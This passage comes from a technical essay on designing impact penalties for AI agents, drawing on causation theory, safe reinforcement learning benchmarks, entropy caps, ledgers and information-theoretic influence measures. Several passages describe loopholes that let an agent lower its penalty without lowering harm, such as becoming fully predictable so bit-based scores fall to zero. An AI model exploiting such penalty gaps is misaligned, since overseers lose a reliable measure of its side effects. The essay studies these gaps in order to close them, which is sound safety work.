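Momentum is not always the better quantity. A 0.06 kg ball that hits a brick wall at 10 m/s and bounces straight back at the same speed gives the wall 1.2 kg·m/s, which is more than the vase receives in case A, but the wall doesn't move and gains practically no energy. Dowe (1999), in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising*, makes a related point about his theory with a tennis ball and a wall, where the collision is a genuine causal interaction but doesn't cause the wall to remain standing. A designer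 could give walls a weight of zero in the penalty, or penalize a transfer of momentum only when some energy is transferred too.

None of this identifies which of the cart's 4 joules came from the robot. Dowe denied that energy keeps such an identity, and his 1999 paper shows that the theory's causal verdicts also become strange when contributions mix. He imagines an object with 50 units of a conserved quantity that fails if it has fewer than 45. One event adds 20 units and a later one removes 30, which leaves 40. The first event and the failure involve the same object and the same quantity, so an unbroken causal thread links them, and the theory implies that adding 20 units caused the object to have too few. Dowe found this unacceptable and combined the theory with a requirement about chances, but by 2004 he was willing to count a heater as a partial cause of a cold room's final temperature.

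If the agent was the one that added the 20 units, how many of the remaining 40 are the agent's? The answer depends on the bookkeeping rule:

- If the 30 units drain evenly from the mixture, 11.4 of the agent's units remain.
- If the units added last leave first, none remain.
- If the units added last leave last, all 20 remain.

Physics gives no reason to prefer any of these. A designer can avoid the choice by penalizing the agent for the 20 units when they arrive and ignoring what happens to them afterwards. But if the penalty also covers what the object passes on to others, the designer needs a rule for how much of that came from the agent.

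### Triggers

In case B, the press delivers 250,000 times as much energy as the robot puts into the button. The log correctly records that the robot transmitted 0.002 joules and the mains supplied 500 joules.

The designer can't fix this by raising the penalty weight λ. For the robot to lose 1 point per button press, λ would have to be 500 points per joule. Lifting a 20 kg sack of sand one metre onto a shelf takes 196 joules, so the robot would lose 98,000 points for doing it.

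Something similar can happen when a robot knocks over a vase, the most familiar example of a side effect. Suppose a half-kilogram vase stands on a shelf 2 metres high, and the robot's elbow nudges it toward the edge at 0.1 m/s, just enough for it to slide off. The elbow supplies 0.0025 joules. Gravity supplies another 9.8 joules as the vase falls, nearly 4,000 times as much. In an energy log that includes gravitational energy, those 9.8 joules would trace back to whoever lifted the vase onto the shelf.

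Philosophers have noticed that triggers are a distinct kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 1997 paper by W. Krajewski called *Energetic, Informational, and Triggering Causes*. Triggers are difficult for a designer because the energy they receive is almost unrelated to the energy they release, and neither has much to do with the stakes. The same button press could crush a hand or an empty box, and a stop button may need just as much force as a start button.

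One remedy is to count every joule an object receives after the agent's action sets a process going, regardless of where the energy comes from. This works for the vase, because the program can follow it from the elbow to the floor and count the 9.8 joules it gains as it falls. However, the penalty then includes energy that the agent did not transmit. With the press, the program must first establish that the button started it. Only a control signal with negligible energy passes from the button to the press, so the designer needs to trace information as well, or else put the press inside the agent's boundary in advance.

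### Penalties on contact, speed and force

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have penalized agents for collisions for years, though mostly with cruder measures than momentum or energy. Ray, Achiam and Amodei wrote *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to prepare for agents that train directly in the real world, where a mistake made while exploring could injure someone. Their software, Safety Gym, came out in 2019. In its Goal tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a target. The documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, describes three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no obstacles. Level 1 has hazardous areas that the robot must avoid and one vase that it can hit without penalty. Level 2 has more hazards and several vases, and the robot must avoid them all.

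By default, the cost at each step is 1 if the robot violates any constraint and 0 otherwise. A robot that brushes against a vase therefore receives the same cost as one that knocks it across the room. Ji and colleagues, who built the successor *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), argue that the cost should vary with the vase's velocity, and that an agent learns less when the software merges several violations into a single 1. Multiplying that velocity by the vase's mass would give the momentum penalty from case A.

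In the successor, the robot incurs a cost for touching or displacing a vase. Ji and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Ant on the level 2 Goal task. With PPO, a standard training method that ignores the costs, it earned a reward of 86.14 per episode at a cost of 165.60. PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the weight on costs whenever they exceed a limit (here 25 per episode), brought the cost down to zero, but the reward fell to 1.01. On the level 1 task, the same method earned a reward of 21.33 at a cost of 23.60.

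These figures suggest that a penalty for contact can leave an agent doing almost nothing in a cluttered room, even when it is allowed some contact. They don't show how much of this is due to the vases, because the costs for vases and hazards are added together. The training method matters too. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high initial weight on costs can interfere with the task, and that results with this family of methods depend heavily on such settings.

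Later work still uses many of the same costs. The tasks in *SB-TRPO* (2025) include costs for touching or displacing hazards, leaving safe areas and exceeding speed limits. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), four walking or hopping robots each incur a cost of 1 whenever they exceed a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. A speed limit measures the robot's own motion rather than what it transmits to other objects, so a slow robot could knock over a vase without incurring a cost.

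If a penalty depends on the impulse in each contact, moving an agent from one physics engine to another could change its penalty even if it behaves identically. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark derived from *Safety-Gymnasium*, compares the two simulators on the speed-limit task, with ten training runs of the Ant robot in each. In both, the robot settled at a reward near 3,000 and a cost that hovered around the limit of 25. But the developers don't claim that the simulators match step by step, partly because they handle contact differently. A designer should compare the logs from both engines for a few standard collisions before reusing the penalty's weights.

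Force penalties are closer to a measure of transmission. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot hand with five fingers to touch things gently. They define impact at step t as

m_t = max(0, f_{t+1} − f_t)

where f_t is the force on a fingertip sensor. Only an increase in force counts. This deals neatly with static support, because a hand that holds a vase still incurs no further penalty after it has picked it up. A hand that squeezes the vase incurs a penalty while it tightens its grip, even though the vase gains no net momentum.

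The penalty for each sensor is (1 − a(m)) × m, where a(m) = 1/(1 + e^{2(m − 2)}) is the acceptability of an impact of m newtons. Small impacts add almost no penalty, while those well above 2 newtons add a penalty nearly equal to their size. A single jump from 0 to 5 newtons adds about 5.0, but ten increases of half a newton add about 0.24 in total, so splitting the push lowers the penalty by a factor of about 20. This would be a loophole in a penalty on total momentum, but Huang and colleagues want the hand to press slowly, because a sudden force is more likely to do damage. They write that the acceptability function would ideally express the probability of damage and be learned from actual breakages, but they didn't have enough data on damage.

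In the main task, the hand earned a reward for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force. In simulation, agents trained on the task reward alone learned quickly but struck the block hard. Agents that also received the penalty learned to avoid touching anything, because they encountered the penalty before the reward. Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a third term, a small reward when the agent predicted the penalty wrongly. This encouraged the agents to explore contact, particularly light contact. They learned the task as quickly as agents without a penalty, and did it more gently.

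The researchers then made the block fragile, so that any impact above 3 newtons broke it and ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5. This time the agents without a penalty failed, because they broke the block a few times and learned to leave it alone. Agents with both the penalty and the curiosity term learned to press the block, in simulation and on a physical hand. The penalty can therefore help an agent with its task, since it gives the agent feedback on how hard it is pressing before the block breaks.

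These are simple tasks with one block. The penalty also covers only the robot's own contacts, because the sensors are on the robot. If the hand pushed a cart gently and the cart rolled into a vase, only the gentle push would count. A simulator can apply the same formula to the contact between the cart and the vase, because it computes those forces too, but a physical robot would need sensors on the vase.

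### Capping entropy production

Fowler's forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* offers a proposal that covers triggers better than a log of the agent's own transfers does. Entropy is a physical measure of how dispersed energy is, and processes such as friction, burning and breakage produce it. The strawberry problem is to get a very capable AI system to do something modest but difficult, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells, without causing anything weird or disruptive. Fowler takes the problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky by way of Rob Bensinger.

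Fowler's solution is to require the system to keep the predicted rate of entropy production in its local region within some margin δ of what the rate would have been if the system had not acted. Fowler conjectures that useful work needs much less entropy production than an existential disaster does, so some value of δ should permit the work and rule out the disaster. The post offers no experiment or estimate to support this.

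The cap counts everything the region dissipates, whoever supplies the energy. In case B, if all 500 joules end up as heat at room temperature (293 kelvin), they produce 500/293 = 1.7 joules per kelvin of entropy. All of that entropy counts toward the cap, although the robot supplied only 0.002 joules of the energy. The cap also distinguishes the elastic bounce, which produces no entropy, from the collision in which the vase sticks to the cart.

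The cap is still a poor measure of stakes. A 2-kilowatt electric heater produces 6.8 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, as much as four strokes of the press. A δ large enough to let the robot turn on a heater would therefore also let it crush four things a second. An e-mail that dismisses the staff produces hardly any entropy when the agent sends it, and its effects may occur outside the local region.

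The cap isn't production-based because it uses an inaction baseline, so it would miss the robot's pushing of the button if someone else was about to start the press anyway. A production-based version would count only the entropy produced along processes that start with the agent, but using it would require showing that the button started the press.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection to the baseline, arguing that impact measures that rely on counterfactuals always have to deal with chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until two courses of events no longer resemble each other. The commenter advised giving up counterfactuals and learning the world's "causal backbone" instead. Fowler replied that a reasonably accurate approximation of the counterfactual entropy production is enough.

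The reply is plausible for a quiet room, where the total heat output barely depends on the unpredictable paths of individual air molecules. It is less convincing when a small difference can decide whether something large happens, such as whether a worker walks over and uses the press. The predicted baseline could then be wrong by a whole stroke of the press, and averaging over possible futures would give a rate that matches none of them. Fowler concedes that the estimate and the resulting behavior can go arbitrarily wrong in pathological environments, but adds that this is true of any proposal for safe AI.

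Fowler also suggests measuring the entropy the agent produces while it searches for a plan. Because computation produces some entropy, the measurement sets an upper limit on the number of steps in the search, whatever hardware the agent runs on. The limit is still far too loose to be useful, because by Fowler's account it is many orders of magnitude above what today's computers achieve.

### What stays constant in software

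Much of what software agents do involves no physical quantity worth measuring, and data is not conserved because programs can copy it freely. But programmers create some quantities that are conserved, as momentum is, by writing software that keeps their totals constant. A payment system subtracts $100 from one account when it adds $100 to another. An administrator who gives one team 500 gigabytes of a fixed storage allowance has to take them from another team or from a reserve. Tokens on a shared ledger pass from holder to holder without being duplicated.

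The rule can have exceptions. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account without debiting another customer's, so the total of its customers' deposits rises. Some token systems let an issuer create new tokens. The designer can restore the balance by giving the issuer an account that goes below zero whenever it creates money. Every credit should then have a matching debit, so if the agent uses administrator rights to write a larger number into an account, the designer can detect the change by its missing debit.

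With such a ledger, the designer can penalize the agent for the size of every change it makes to an account outside its boundary. The penalty must count decreases as well as increases. If it counted only increases, the agent could move $100 from another department's budget into its own without being penalized. The table shows what this penalty would count for a purchasing agent whose own budget is inside the boundary.

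| What the agent does | Amount counted | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier $100 from its budget | $100 | The goods arrive |
| Pays the same bill in 100 parts | $100 | The goods arrive |
| Sends $100 to a stranger | $100 | The money is gone |
| Takes $100 from another department | $100 | The department is short |
| Raises an employee's spending limit from $1,000 to $1 million | $0 | The employee can now spend the money |
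| Cuts a product's price from $40 to $4 | $0 | The firm sells 10,000 units and takes in $360,000 less |
| Edits the configuration file in case E | $0 | A nightly job copies the change to 1,000 machines |

The penalty works best on direct transfers, and it limits the damage from mistakes that move large sums. But it treats a fair purchase the same as a gift to a stranger, because the ledger doesn't record the goods received in return. The designer would need a second ledger for goods, and some way of comparing their value with money, to tell the two apart.

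The last three rows are the software equivalents of the button in case B. A price, a spending limit or a configuration file controls transfers that other people or programs carry out. Raising an employee's spending limit frees them to spend an extra $999,000, but most employees never use their full limit, so counting the whole increase as a transfer would overstate the effect. The effect of a price change is even harder to measure, because it depends on how many customers buy the product. A designer also can't judge the importance of a line in a configuration file from the storage it takes up.

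A storage quota can make a loss look like a gain. If the agent deletes the only copy of another team's 50-gigabyte archive, the ledger records 50 gigabytes returned to that team's allowance. A penalty on changes of either sign would count the deletion, but it would be just as large if the agent deleted 50 gigabytes of temporary files.

Money is easier to trace than energy in one respect, because a programmer can give each token a serial number and record which ones are spent. Suppose the agent sends $100 to an account that already holds $300, and the owner then spends $200. In an ordinary account, the agent's part of that spending could be $50, $100 or nothing, depending on the bookkeeping rule. Serial numbers settle the amount and satisfy the requirement that the *same* quantity survive the exchange, which Dowe thought physical energy could not meet. The benefit is limited, because the owner's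 software may choose tokens in any order, and it makes no important difference whether it picks the ones that came from the agent.

### How freely to choose the quantity

Money recorded in a ledger would not count as a conserved quantity under Dowe's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory covers only *universally* conserved quantities, with current science as the best guide to which those are, and nothing in economics or psychology could count as a conservation law. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the theory as a general account of causation partly because it can't deal with cases in economics. A penalty on transfers of money is therefore only analogous to the theory, since no physical conservation law supports it.

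In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton (2003) argues against the idea that all of nature obeys one principle of cause and effect. He argues that such a principle either rules out something a science could otherwise have found or adds nothing to the science. If the conserved-quantity theory is restricted to a few favored quantities, such as energy and momentum, new physics may refute it. Certain Newtonian systems already violate the conservation of both, and in general relativity physicists often can't define the energy and momentum of an extended system. Loosening the definition to allow any quantity avoids that risk, but it lets in the artificial quantities Norton warns about.

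The danger of refutation hardly matters for a storeroom, because a penalty needs only a quantity that balances in the environment where the agent works. Norton thinks the process theory succeeds better than any other account he knows at the limited job of labelling which processes in present science are causal. Kistler (2021), in *Physics’ Contribution to Causation*, is more optimistic than Norton about causation in physics. He explains causation in terms of conserved quantities, and holds that it necessarily involves the transfer of some amount of such a quantity. Norton also allows that causal ideas can be useful within suitable domains, much as physicists can treat heat as a conserved fluid so long as nothing converts heat into work or work into heat. The designer needs to check that such conditions hold where the agent works. A log of heat alone would stop balancing as soon as the robot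 dragged a box across the floor, because friction turns work into heat.

Inventing quantities is a more serious danger, because it can happen without any obvious error. The conserved-quantity theory excludes the shadow of the robot's arm. But a programmer could define a quantity called "shade", equal to the area of each object that lies in shadow, and add a reserve entry that keeps the total constant. When the arm's shadow moves from the table to the glass, the table loses shade and the glass gains it. The glass's gain is matched by changes elsewhere, so it passes the test that caught the false transfer between selected accounts. The robot would then incur a penalty for casting a shadow on the glass.

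The entries for shade balance only because the programmer made them balance. Nothing in the simulation depends on them, so the glass behaves the same whether or not it has shade. But a vase that gains momentum moves, and an account that gains $100 can make payments it couldn't make before. Before using a quantity in a penalty, the designer should therefore change how much of it an object has and run the simulation to see whether the object behaves differently. This tests for dependence, but the designer runs it only once for each kind of quantity.

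This test would still allow some bad choices. A designer could create "risk points", give the agent a fixed supply and have the software move some of them to an object whenever a classifier judges that the agent has harmed it. If the software also locked any object with too many points, the points would affect the object's behavior and pass the test. The total would stay constant, and each act judged harmful would appear in the log as a transfer from the agent. But the transfer would only record the classifier's judgement, so the penalty would be no better or worse than the classifier.

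## Measuring an agent's influence in bits

A robot that presses a button and a software agent that edits a configuration file transfer almost no energy and no money, but each determines what something else does next. Information theory measures this kind of influence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the press in case B comes down exactly when the robot presses the button, and the robot does so half the time. Anyone who sees whether the button is pressed then learns one bit about the press, regardless of whether its stroke delivers 500 joules or 5.

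John Collier's theory of causation concerns a particular token of information that passes from cause to effect. The measures that machine-learning researchers use go back to Claude Shannon's work on communication and describe probability distributions rather than single events. If only one thing could have happened, these measures are zero. To score a run in bits, a designer therefore has to decide what else the agent might have done, and most of the difficulties below come from that decision.

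### Four measures

In information theory, *entropy* measures the uncertainty about a variable as H = Σ p log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% chance of happening has 0.47 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* is the drop in the entropy of one variable when someone learns the value of another:

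I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose the press is unreliable, and comes down with probability 0.9 if the robot presses the button and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the robot presses the button half the time, the uncertainty about whether the press comes down is 1 bit before anyone looks at the button and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the button and the press share 0.53 bits of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, and two things can share it without either influencing the other. For example, two lamps wired to one switch share 1 bit if someone sets the switch at random.

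*Conditional mutual information*, I(X;Y|Z), is the information X and Y still share when a third variable Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. For the two lamps, it is 0 bits given the switch's position, because that position determines whether each lamp is on.

*Transfer entropy* applies this idea to variables that change over time. It is the information that the past of X provides about the present of Y, given the past of Y. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at each step and raises its arm for heads, and a lamp lights up one step after each raised arm. The lamp's history doesn't help predict whether it will light up, but the arm's history predicts this perfectly, so the transfer entropy from arm to lamp is 1 bit per step.

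*Directed information* adds up such contributions over a whole run:

I(X → Y) = Σ_i I(X_1…X_i ; Y_i | Y_1…Y_{i−1})

The term for step i uses only the values of X up to that step, which gives the measure a direction. Suppose the lamp now flickers at random, and the robot raises its arm whenever the lamp was on one step earlier. Over ten steps, the two records share nine bits of information. The directed information is nine bits from lamp to arm and zero from arm to lamp, because the arm's movements don't help predict the lamp. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, use directed information from an agent's actions to later states to measure how much information the agent passes to its environment.

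### A switch that toggles

The storeroom light has a switch that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Suppose the light starts on half the time, and the robot flips the switch half the time without looking. Four cases are equally likely:

| Light before | Robot | Light after |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Leaves the switch | Off |
| Off | Flips the switch | On |
| On | Leaves the switch | On |
| On | Flips the switch | Off |

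Someone who knows only that the robot flipped the switch can't tell whether the light is now on, so the action and the outcome share 0 bits of information. If they also know whether the light was on before, they can work it out, so the action and the outcome share 1 bit given the earlier state. Logicians call this mechanism exclusive or. A penalty on plain mutual information, which ignores the earlier state, would let the robot control the light without being penalized.

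The average causal effect, a common statistic that isn't measured in bits, has the same problem. It compares how often an outcome occurs when an experimenter forces the cause to happen with how often it occurs when the experimenter prevents the cause. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) show this with the same mechanism in *Quantifying causal influences*. The light is on half the time in both conditions, so the average causal effect is zero.

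Conditioning on the earlier state gives the right total amount of information, but James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, deny that the information measured this way flows from the action. In their example, X is a series of coin tosses, and each value of Y is the exclusive or of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. But X's history alone predicts nothing about Y's next value, and adding Y's history then supplies the whole bit. The information comes from both histories together, but transfer entropy counts all of it as coming from X.

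James and colleagues then let two independent coin series, X and Y, jointly determine a third, Z, by the same rule. The transfer entropy from each coin to Z is now 0. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on the other coin, gives 1 bit for each, for a total of 2 bits of apparent flow into a variable that holds only 1. They explain that conditioning on a variable removes the information it duplicates but adds the information that only the combination contains. They would count as flow only the information that one source uniquely provides, and they note that researchers had not agreed on how to measure it.

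This objection matters little for a penalty when the other contributor is a lamp, because the robot that turns on the light has changed it and there is nobody else to share the bit with. But if two robots have switches for one light at opposite ends of an aisle, each would be penalized for a full bit. The designer would need a rule for dividing the bit, as with two robots that push the same cart.

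### Why a predictable agent scores zero

The conditional measure has a worse defect, because its score is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a given state, whatever that action destroys. The information that an action shares with anything else can't exceed the action's entropy, and this agent's action has no entropy once the state is known.

Suppose a vase breaks if and only if the robot swings its arm while passing, and the robot swings it with probability p.

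| Probability of a swing | Observed information per pass | Vases broken in 100 passes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 90 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 100 |

Because the penalty is lower for more predictable agents, a robot that breaks half the vases can bring its penalty down to zero by breaking all of them. Some standard training methods produce completely predictable agents from the start. Magrans de Abril and Kanai, for example, use the deep deterministic policy gradient, which learns a single action for each state.

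Transfer entropy has the same defect. If every run starts the same way and nothing in it is random, the vase breaks at the same step each time, so the robot's history doesn't improve a prediction based on the vase's own history. If the starting positions vary, the transfer entropy can be positive even for a deterministic policy, because the vase's history is no longer enough to predict what the robot will do. But it then measures how much the starting positions vary, and it returns to zero when the designer conditions on the full state.

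Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe a case where the record of a run cannot show whether one part of a system influences another. Each of two lamps copies the state the other had one step earlier. One starts on and the other off, so they blink alternately. Each lamp's past is enough to predict it, so the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, although each lamp completely controls the other. If each lamp is instead wired to reverse its own state at every step, neither affects the other, but they blink exactly as before, so no statistic computed from the blinking can distinguish the two arrangements.

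### Forcing the action

An experimenter could distinguish them by holding one lamp on and watching the other. Ay and Polani build their measure on such interventions, and compare it to pouring dye into a river to see where the water goes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of interventions they use, do(x) means setting a variable to x regardless of what would normally have determined it. The *information flow* from X to Y is

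I(X → Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y|do(x)) log₂ [p(y|do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y|do(x′))]

The experimenter forces X to each of its values, records how Y responds, and measures how much each response differs from the average response. Other variables can be held fixed at the same time. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) interprets the measure as the total effect of X on Y when no other variables are held fixed, and as a direct effect when some are. For the blinking lamps, Ay and Polani report a flow of 1 bit when the lamps copy each other and 0 bits when they don't.

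A designer can sometimes skip the experiment. According to *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011), observed responses are close to forced ones when little directed information runs from the rest of the system into the variables to be forced. A robot that picks its actions by tossing coins meets this condition, so its log can replace the experiment, but a trained robot's log can't because the robot reacts to what it sees.

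Interventions bring back the dependence that a production-based penalty was meant to avoid. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two relays copy the same coin toss, and a lamp copies the first relay. With the second relay held fixed, the flow from the first relay to the lamp is 1 bit. They then change the lamp so that it copies the first relay only when the relays agree, and behaves randomly otherwise. Since the relays always agree, the lamp does exactly what it did before, but the flow drops to 0.31 bits because of what the lamp would do if they disagreed. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) questions more generally whether a measure based on perturbing a system describes the system when nobody perturbs it, and proposes an alternative that needs no intervention.

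Forcing the action doesn't by itself fix the problem of predictable agents either, because the formula weights each forced action by its probability, p(x). If the earlier state is held fixed and the policy is deterministic, one action gets all the weight. The average response is then the same as the response to that action, so the flow is zero.

Janzing and colleagues avoid some of this with a measure they call *causal strength*. They cut the arrow from X to Y in a causal diagram and replace the input Y received from X with random values drawn from X's overall distribution. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), between the system's distribution before the cut (P) and after it (Q). It measures how badly Q predicts data that come from P.

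Janzing and colleagues start from conditions they consider natural for a measure of causal strength, though they don't claim that every reasonable measure must meet them. If X is the only influence on Y and nothing else connects them, the strength of X's influence should equal their mutual information. The strength should also depend only on Y's direct causes and how Y responds to them, which resembles Hall's thesis that what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to whether one thing produced another. Transfer entropy and Ay and Polani's information flow both fail these conditions.

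A robot that keeps the storeroom light on shows the difference. It finds the light off half the time and flips the switch only then, so the light is always on afterwards.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between action and light | 0 bits |
| Mutual information given the light's earlier state | 0 bits |
| Information flow with nothing held fixed | 0 bits |
| Information flow with the earlier state held fixed | 0 bits |
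| Causal information gain | −1 bit |
| Causal strength | 1 bit |

Causal strength is the only measure that gives the right answer. The robot flips the switch half the time, so random flips at the same rate would leave the light on only half the time, and the robot's actual choices differ from that by one bit. The other score is negative because *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) defines it by the change in entropy when someone intervenes, and forcing the robot's action makes the light less predictable.

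But a robot that flips the switch every time, whether the light is on or off, has a causal strength of zero. Random actions drawn from its own record would also be flips, so the cut changes nothing. To detect this robot's influence, the designer has to compare its action with actions it never takes. Janzing and colleagues discuss one measure that does this, *channel capacity*, which is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce. They describe channel capacity as potential influence and mutual information as factual influence. They prefer mutual information because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. A safety engineer might prefer channel capacity because it takes rare inputs into account, and a dangerous action may be one the agent has hardly ever tried.

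### Causal action influence, step by step

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into a score that a robot can compute while it learns. They start from the fact that a robot arm can move an object only when the arm is close enough to touch it. Over a whole run, any state factor might affect any other, so a causal diagram of the run has arrows between all of them. Most of those effects are absent in any particular state, and removing their arrows leaves what they call the *local causal graph*. They want to know whether this graph contains an arrow from the robot's action to the object's next position.

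Their score, *causal action influence*, is the conditional mutual information between the action A and the next state of object j, in one particular state s:

C_j(s) = I(S′_j ; A | S = s) = average over actions a of D( P(s′_j | s, a) ‖ P(s′_j | s) )

P(s′_j | s, a) is the distribution of the object's next state after action a, and P(s′_j | s) is the average of these distributions over all actions. The score is zero when the arm can't reach the object, because every action then leads to the same prediction, and positive when different actions send the object to different places.

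The average gives every possible action the same probability instead of using the robot's own policy. A robot that always smashes the vase is therefore scored against everything else it could have done, which avoids the problem of predictable agents. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the score is nonzero under one policy that gives every action some chance, it is nonzero under all such policies. The size of the score does depend on which policy is used.

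They compute the score as follows:

1. They train a neural network on recorded steps. Given a state and an action, it outputs a mean and a variance for the object's next position, which they assume follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution.
2. In the state they want to score, they draw K actions at random. K was 64 in the detection tests.
3. The network predicts the object's next position for each action, and they average the 64 predicted distributions into one mixture.
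4. They calculate the divergence of each prediction from the mixture, and average the 64 results.

No exact formula exists for the divergence between a normal distribution and a mixture of normal distributions, so it is approximated, and negative results are replaced with zero. The sampling also limits the true divergence to at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits, because each prediction makes up 1/64 of the mixture it is compared with.

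Because the score depends on the state, it separates the agent's influence from other motion. One test environment has a table that carries the object with it as it turns 45 degrees over 25 steps, then rests for 5. The state includes the table's movement, so the network can predict the turn under every action, and the turn adds nothing to the differences between actions. Similarly, a gust of wind that topples a plant wouldn't count against the robot, as long as the gust would blow whatever the robot did.

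### How well it detects influence

Seitzer and colleagues tested the score in two simulated environments. In 1DSlide, an agent and an object sit on a line, and the agent has to knock the object into a goal zone. In FetchPickAndPlace, an arm with seven joints moves an object on or above a table. The detector had to detect, at each step, whether the agent had influence over the object. Seitzer and colleagues compared causal action influence with three alternatives: the simulator's record of contacts, the entropy of the network's predictions, and the attention weights of a Transformer, which indicate how much the Transformer uses the action when it predicts the object.

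They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random step with influence than to a random step without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC on 1DSlide | AUC on FetchPickAndPlace |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Contacts | 0.89 | 0.79 |
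| Transformer attention | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The learned score can beat the simulator's own contact record because the labels were meant to mark every step where the agent could have moved the object, not just those where it touched it. In 1DSlide, the experimenters simulated the strongest possible acceleration in each direction and checked whether either would have moved the object. No exact test was available for the arm, so they used a heuristic. They recorded how far the arm could move in one step from each of 133,000 starting points, and marked a step as influence if the object lay within that range or the gripper touched it.

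Both labels therefore describe *possible* influence. The contact detector's AUC of 0.79 is what a yes-or-no detector gets if it raises no false alarms and catches 58% of the positive steps, and its other published scores fit that explanation. If so, its only mistakes are steps in which the arm could have touched the object but didn't. A production-based penalty should count only what the robot transmits, so for that purpose the detector would be right about those steps.

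The detector's performance also depends on the test data. About 45% of the steps in the main FetchPickAndPlace test involved influence, compared with only 3.3% in data from a robot that moved at random. The detector performed less well on the random data, as Seitzer and colleagues expected. They also show an episode in which the arm touches the object briefly and then hovers near it. The score jumps at the touch but stays low during the hovering, although according to the heuristic the arm could still reach the object. They attribute the low score to the learned model, and add that the heuristic is sometimes wrong too.

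### Scoring the situation or the act

Suppose a robot next to a vase can either push or rest, and the vase moves with probability 0.9 if the robot pushes and 0.1 if it rests. If both actions are equally likely, the vase moves with probability 0.5 overall. The divergence from 0.5 is 0.53 bits for both 0.9 and 0.1. Causal action influence is the average of these two divergences, so it is 0.53 bits whether the robot pushes or rests.

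Seitzer and colleagues use a score that follows a "but-for" test, in which an action causes an outcome if another action would have led to a different outcome. By that test, an arm that moves away from an object has caused it to stay where it is. They acknowledge that the method can therefore only identify whether the agent has influence in a state, not whether a particular action was a cause.

Using the score as a penalty would therefore punish the robot for being near the vase. A robot that stands next to the vase for 100 steps without touching it would accumulate 53 bits, while one that walks up, knocks it out of reach and leaves would accumulate one or two. The penalty could even encourage the robot to knock the vase away, because it can no longer influence a vase that is out of reach.

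An alternative is to score each action separately by its divergence from the average. Seitzer and colleagues do this to make the robot experiment, choosing the sampled action with the largest divergence. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) uses the same form to measure how much an action changes the distribution of the agent's total future reward. That paper weights the average by the agent's own policy, so a deterministic agent would again score zero.

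With only two actions, individual scores do not distinguish pushing the vase from resting, since both get 0.53 bits. With more actions, the scores depend on how many of them are pushes. If one of ten actions pushes the vase and the other nine do not, the vase moves 18% of the time on average. Pushing then scores 1.79 bits and leaving the vase alone scores 0.04. If nine of the ten actions are different ways of pushing, the scores are reversed, and the robot is penalized heavily for leaving the vase alone.

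A designer can fix this by comparing each action with doing nothing instead of with the average. Pushing then scores 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.54 bits, and resting scores 0. These scores are sensible for a penalty, but they depend on an inaction baseline. Seitzer and colleagues considered comparing actions with what would normally have happened, but decided against it. They point out that the normal outcome can be hard to compute because it depends on everyone else in the environment, and that some agents have no action without influence.

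This baseline covers only one step, so the designer has to predict only the next moment, not a whole alternative future. It still fails in the cat example from the first section, because the robot scores close to zero if the cat is certain to knock the glass off the table in the same step.

One-step scores also miss the collision in case A. When the robot pushes the cart, the vase is too far away for the robot to affect it in the next step. By the time the cart hits the vase, the robot may be too far away to change the result. The vase's score is then zero throughout, though the log of contacts records both the push and the collision. Seitzer and colleagues suggest extending their method to influence between objects, so that it could identify effects that take several steps.

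### Bits and the size of an effect

The number of bits measures how many outcomes the agent can choose between, not how different they are. An e-mail carries one bit whether it chooses between soup and salad for lunch or between keeping and dismissing the staff. The weights w_i in the penalty must account for this difference, as they do for joules.

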